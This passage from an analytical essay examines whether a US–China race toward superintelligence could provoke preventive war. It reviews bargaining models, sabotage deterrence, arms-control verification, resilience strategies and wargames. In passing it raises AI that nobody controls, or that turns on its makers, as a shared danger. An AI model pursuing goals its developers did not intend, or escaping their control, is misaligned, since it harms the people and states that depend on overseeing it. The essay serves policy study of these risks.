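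But a trained model is a set of computer files that its owner can copy to other sites or keep offline, so an attacker could not be sure of destroying every copy. The staff would still know how to build the next model and could work in another city or an allied country. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's programme, and think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed. According to Clark, the RAND researchers note that dispersed, hardened data centres would make an attack even less effective.

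In these respects an AI programme looks more like Iran's nuclear programme than Iraq's single reactor. However, a short delay might be worth more in an AI race. A strike that delays a bomb by six months only postpones the same danger, but an attacker that is six months behind in AI would move six months ahead if it set the leader back by a year. This would work only if the leader could not strike the attacker's data centres, which are just as exposed.

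Advanced chip production is a more concentrated target, because a large share of it is in Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Such a war would have several causes, and historians might find AI's role as hard to judge as the role of Russia's railways in causing the war of 1914.

### Nuclear retaliation

None of the countries whose nuclear programmes were attacked in 1981, 2003, 2007 and 2025 had nuclear weapons. The closest precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed rival's programme is the Soviet Union's 1969 threat against China, which was not carried out.

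Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war to avoid being dominated, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Raising the cost of war in the example shows how strong this restraint could be:

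| Yearly cost of war, as a share of the prize (*c*) | Value of war now | Belief in the shift needed for war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | No belief is enough |

At a cost of 0.45, war is worth 0.5, while a single year in which the rival concedes everything is worth 1, so the country prefers peace even if it is certain the shift will come.

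An attacker might hope that its strike would stay limited. Suppose it loses 0.1 if the strike does stay limited and 2 if it leads to a nuclear exchange. Once the chance of an exchange is about 16 per cent, the average loss reaches 0.4, and no belief is enough to justify attacking. If the loss from an exchange is 10 instead of 2, a 3 per cent chance is enough to rule out the attack.

This is probably the best reason to think that a preventive war over AI is unlikely. It is weaker if leaders believe they are about to lose their independence, because even a nuclear war may not seem many times worse than that. It fails if they think their nuclear weapons will soon be useless. Brundage warns in the RAND and Perry World House volume that a state in this position may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

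Fearon does not claim that nuclear weapons make war impossible. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The more both sides care about the issue, the higher the bids may go. A dispute over which country will dominate the other could therefore be very dangerous even if neither could conquer the other.

### Catching up instead

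A declining state has less reason to fight if it can recover. The Soviet Union answered the American atomic monopoly by building its own bomb, with help from spies.

AI may be easier to copy, because spies could steal a model's files and engineers can learn a lot from a rival's published work and products. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. States could also use secret sabotage instead of open attack, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on such sabotage.

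A country that expects to catch up, as Britain hoped to in the 1930s, may do better to wait. Suppose war again costs 0.1 in the example, but the country's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 per cent and later returns to 50. War now is worth 4, while waiting is worth about 4.2 if the bad period lasts one year but only 3.9 if it lasts two. Whether even a very large shift causes war can therefore depend on how long the rival's lead is expected to last. Patell and Guest similarly say that promises of restraint might need to last only until other countries catch up, but they also warn that a small lead in AI could grow into a much larger one.

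However, a rival that catches up creates a window for the leader, as British rearmament did for Germany. If the leader's advantage will last only one year, fighting is worth 8 to it and peace 6.4, so it attacks.

This is one possible explanation for why Burdette and Demelash think states are more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. Nuclear weapons can change the result here too. If each side loses 0.45 by going to war, the leader gets 4.5 from fighting and more than 9 from peace, so it lets the follower catch up.

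### Railways, reactors and data centres

Russia's railways and rival nuclear programmes were both visible enough for governments to make plans around them. AI shares some features with each:

| | Russian railways before 1914 | Nuclear programmes | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Several years | Years of work, then a sudden change | Slow construction, possibly very fast software |
| What a rival can see | Track, loans and army plans | The main plants, but perhaps not secret ones | Data centres, but not what runs on them |
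| Expected date | 1917 | An estimated time to a first bomb | Disputed, with no agreed finishing point |
| Could a strike stop it? | Only by starting a general war | Sometimes, if it depends on one plant | Doubtful, and possibly only for a short time |

Data centres, like the railways, take time to build, and Delaney notes that rivals can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images. A government can therefore watch a rival's construction and argue about what it will mean in three years.

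The software is easier to hide, like a secret enrichment plant. A rival can't easily tell from outside which algorithms a data centre is running or how capable the resulting AI is, and Delaney expects this to get harder as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. As in Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden weapons programmes, a government that can't rule out a breakthrough may attack a rival that hasn't had one.

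With AI, nobody knows exactly which event to fear. A first nuclear test is unmistakable, but experts already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often misleading. Two governments might look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead. Neither would then see a closing window, but both might be overconfident in a crisis.

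Most AI is also a commercial product. Another reader of Delaney's post expects even superintelligence to look mostly like one, so rivals would see something closer to the gradual military adoption of computers than to the invention of nuclear weapons. If so, the window for a preventive attack could close before any state decided to attack.

In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals' AI can do, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Window theory partly supports both views, since secrecy encourages attacks based on suspicion alone and speed leaves less time for concessions. Like Kreps, Delaney favours more openness, but he accepts that it could backfire because a government that learns more about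 its rival's AI may become more worried.

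## Proposals for avoiding war over AI

Van Evera's theory suggests that governments can make a war over AI less likely by making the coming shift in power smaller, making a later conflict look less likely, or correcting false beliefs about the shift. Each current proposal relies mainly on one of these approaches, though most also use the others. All the proposals face the commitment problem.

### Deterring the race with sabotage

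Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to prevent a large shift in power by ensuring that any attempt at one would fail. They expect a government that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence to disable the rival's project, because it would otherwise face either an overwhelmingly powerful rival or an AI that nobody controls. If every government knows this, none should try. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply.

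The sabotage could be cyberattacks on data centres or, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would explain in advance how they might escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres.

This is the logic that Debs and Monteiro described for weapons programmes. It also avoids the commitment problem, because nobody has to trust a superintelligent rival if there isn't one.

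But the threat has to be very reliable. In the bargaining example, the whole prize is worth 10, so two equal rivals at peace get 5 each. A country that wins the AI race keeps half the prize this year and all of it afterwards, for a total of 9.5. If its rival catches it in time and goes to war, the racing country gets 4. It will therefore race unless it thinks its rival has more than about an 82 per cent chance of catching it. If the rival only wrecks the project, the racing country gets 4.5, and the chance has to exceed 90 per cent to deter it. Milder sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it deters only if it is almost certain to happen and to work.

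Soon after the proposal appeared, three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could also prevent the attack. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

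The point about targets applies better to bombing than to covert sabotage, which might need to damage only one training run. But covert sabotage can look like an ordinary technical failure, and a government that doesn't realise it has been punished won't learn anything about the threat.

The missing threshold is harder to deal with, because the trigger would be a gradual improvement in software that the rival has good reason to hide. A defender of the proposal could reply that nuclear deterrence also worked with vague red lines, since neither superpower knew exactly what would make the other use its weapons, but in the Cold War a country could usually tell whether it was under attack. Mazarr also thinks the nuclear analogy is backwards, because the Cold War stayed peaceful when neither side could gain by striking first, while the proposal would depend on constant readiness to strike first.

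Sabotage might also make later AI projects harder to detect, because a developer that had been attacked once would probably try to hide its next project. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the 2025 bombing.

### Agreeing not to race

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from two assumptions that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually make: the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect the race to provoke an attack, but they do not defend the assumptions themselves.

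If the assumptions hold, China or Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could escape this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the second assumption. The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, in which case the United States might lose.

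A rival considering an attack would also have to fear nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman answer that it might prefer a limited cyber or conventional attack, because it would not be certain that the United States would escalate. They add that an AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and that whoever controlled it could overwhelm democratic checks at home.

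This is a strong argument against racing for a decisive advantage, but it doesn't give much basis for predicting war. Fearon rejects the assumption that AI would give a country such an advantage. If he is right, rivals have less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race. The argument against racing does not apply to a government that builds powerful AI to make its economy richer, although rivals might still suspect that government of seeking a decisive advantage.

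*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a more pessimistic model, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whether or not the other does, so trust alone would not help.

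Which description fits depends largely on how dangerous winning would be. In the example, racing alone is worth 9.5 and mutual restraint is worth 5. If a disaster would leave the winner with nothing, restraint is better only when the chance of disaster is above about 47 per cent. If the disaster would also destroy something worth another 10, that threshold falls to 23 per cent. Two governments could accept the same model but disagree about the chance of disaster, and the one that thought winning was fairly safe would cheat. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could create conditions for cooperation.

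An agreement would also need verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in general in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are often identical and inspectors would have to examine both commercial and military secrets.

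Another proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and profitable markets. This might make military systems easier to monitor, but it would do little about a superintelligence that a company developed as a commercial product.

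Vaynman and Volpe have the better case on verification for now, because American companies are developing their most advanced models as commercial products. A separate government project like the Manhattan Project would be easier to recognise. If inspectors could reliably detect such a project early, a ban would solve the commitment problem as deterrence does, by preventing a country from gaining strength it might later abuse.

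### Making the shift survivable

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller took the idea from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

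Mueller had earlier sorted the ways of averting an attack on an AI programme into three groups. A country can protect the programme so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rewards for leaving it alone. He pointed out that retaliation is difficult after a covert attack, such as a cyberattack or an assassination, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection does not require identifying the attacker, which is a good reason to prioritise it.

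Being able to counter a rival's new weapons also makes the shift in power smaller. In the earlier example, a country feared that its chance of winning a war would fall by 40 percentage points, and it attacked if it thought the chance of this happening was more than one in six. If better defences cut the feared fall to 20 points, it attacks only if it thinks the chance is more than one in three. If they cut the fall to five points, the country does better to stay at peace even when it is certain the fall will come.

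Resilience also reduces the commitment problem, because a country that can resist coercion has less need to trust its rival's promises. But this helps only the country that has the defences. American resilience makes the United States less afraid of a Chinese lead and a Chinese attack less likely to succeed. It does not make China less afraid of an American lead, and might make it more afraid if Chinese leaders thought the same defences would protect the United States against retaliation. The strategy would reassure both countries only if China had comparable protection, which few American officials would want to help it build.

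Dispersing and hardening data centres could also briefly increase the incentive to attack that it is meant to reduce. The work takes years, and a rival already considering an attack would have a reason to carry it out before the work was finished.

Resilience may be impossible if superintelligence is as powerful as its strongest advocates expect. The strategy is most useful if AI brings large but manageable advantages.

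### Promises of restraint

As an alternative to threatened sabotage, Mazarr proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also show restraint in using its new AI capabilities, so that it did not appear to want to subjugate anyone. It would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep up with its rivals and make its society harder to disrupt.

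The two kinds of restraint address different fears. When the country that is falling behind pledges not to attack, it reassures the leader but still has to worry about what the leader will do later. Only restraint by the leader addresses the commitment problem, and even that does not guarantee the leader will stay restrained. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and so relies most on resilience.

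Others doubt that China would keep its promises. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argues that China has consistently accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and that agreed AI rules would mostly constrain the United States. This is a fair objection to rules that only one side enforces, but it is less persuasive against a pledge that either side can abandon as soon as the other breaks it. The agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear sites has lasted on that basis.

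Secret violations are a harder problem. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a model in which two countries first decide how closely to supervise their own AI companies. Then, until AGI arrives, each repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying, so the paper treats licensing, facility audits, registers of computing power and similar measures as part of national security. A country that fears a catastrophe will be less tempted to cheat in ways that make one more likely, but others can stop a country that simply wants to reach AGI first only if they detect its cheating.

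They also find that verification loses force as AGI seems to get closer, because little time remains to punish a cheat. Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose cheating is worth 1 to a country, and a country caught cheating loses 0.2 a year, starting at once, until AGI arrives. With future losses discounted by a tenth each year, the punishment deters only if its expected cost is greater than 1:

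| Years until AGI | Expected cost if detection is certain | Expected cost if the chance of detection is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

In both columns, the agreement holds if AGI is ten years away but fails if it is five years away. The punishment stops working if a country believes AGI is five years away, even if that belief is wrong.

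RAND suggests preparing measures that make a country's position after AGI depend on how it behaved before. This is sensible, but somebody would have to enforce them against a country that had cheated and might by then be overwhelmingly strong. The commitment problem therefore remains, unless the measures rely on something that country cannot take by force.

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, divides the race for AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. An agreement looks most feasible in the first phase, when neither side has much to give up. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival, so governments may not know how long the first phase will last.

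Actual diplomacy between the United States and China has been much more modest. In November 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes this as a possible foundation for talks on mutual restraint. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called simply an AI dialogue. According to Reuters, the two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

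An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is useful because AI systems can cause damage that nobody ordered. It doesn't limit what either country can build or what it may do with a lead. The dialogue could eventually produce such limits, but agreeing to talk does not solve the commitment problem.

### What players do in games

Nobody has watched a government decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme, so researchers have turned to strategic games. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game that examines when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the speed of AI affect the risks they take, and what calms or destabilises the competition. These questions are very close to those that window theory raises. RAND presents its findings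 as initial observations and hypotheses, and early plays of a game can support little more. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier, broader game about how national leaders cope with AGI's economic, military and cultural effects.

RAND also ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026 on the platform that Predd and colleagues used. The players, who included former federal officials, acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China exploited American anger about job losses and AI safety, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify those responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They also found that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough.

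These results support Mueller's doubts that threats of retaliation would deter covert attacks. They are not evidence that China would attack, because the attack was a premise of the scenario.

More direct evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game from outside RAND in which teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. Drawing on 43 games over four years, its developers reported in 2024 that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

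Window theory predicts this behaviour, and nobody had instructed the players to attack. But players who start a war in a game do not risk their own cities. They also know from the start that the game is about extremely powerful AI, while real leaders may doubt that it is coming. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations, but repeating the games does not remove either difference. Games are more useful for finding options and misunderstandings that planners had missed than for estimating how often a government would choose war.

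### Can warnings create a window?

People who tell leaders that AI will be decisive may help create the danger of war if leaders act on what they believe about a power shift. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger said the competition over AI leaves room for misunderstanding and "self-induced fears" because it is all about expectations for the future. Mueller warned against treating it as a race in which one country must win and then use its victory to dominate the world.

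Some of the people spreading this picture stand to gain from it. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek military contracts and lighter regulation, and that the idea may rest on misconceptions about China's aims. Wang also co-wrote the proposal to deter a race by threatening sabotage. He may sincerely believe both messages, but Chinese officials who read them together could reasonably conclude that the United States intends to win and expects others to try to stop it.

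The proposals for preventing war carry some of the same risk. Threatening sabotage makes sense only if leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would endanger their survival, so advocates of the threat have to persuade governments that it would. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the claim conditionally, but officials may remember the decisive advantage and forget the condition. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is safer in this respect because it does not depend on anyone believing that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest.

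If the advantage is real, keeping quiet about it would not remove the danger. Governments have their own analysts who could find it, and a leader who learned of the shift late would have less time to negotiate. A warning that includes reasons for doubt, such as Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive, is less likely to cause panic than a slogan about winning.

So far the warnings do not seem to have convinced Beijing that a window is closing. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. They regard the competition as gradual and think that using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr thinks this is roughly correct, because superintelligence will probably emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields. But he accepts that perceptions could change quickly if one clear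 threshold appeared.

If they did change, the United States would find it hard to talk China out of its fear. A country that is pulling ahead has a reason to play down its lead. American reassurances would be especially hard to believe if American companies and officials were telling the public that the winner would take everything.
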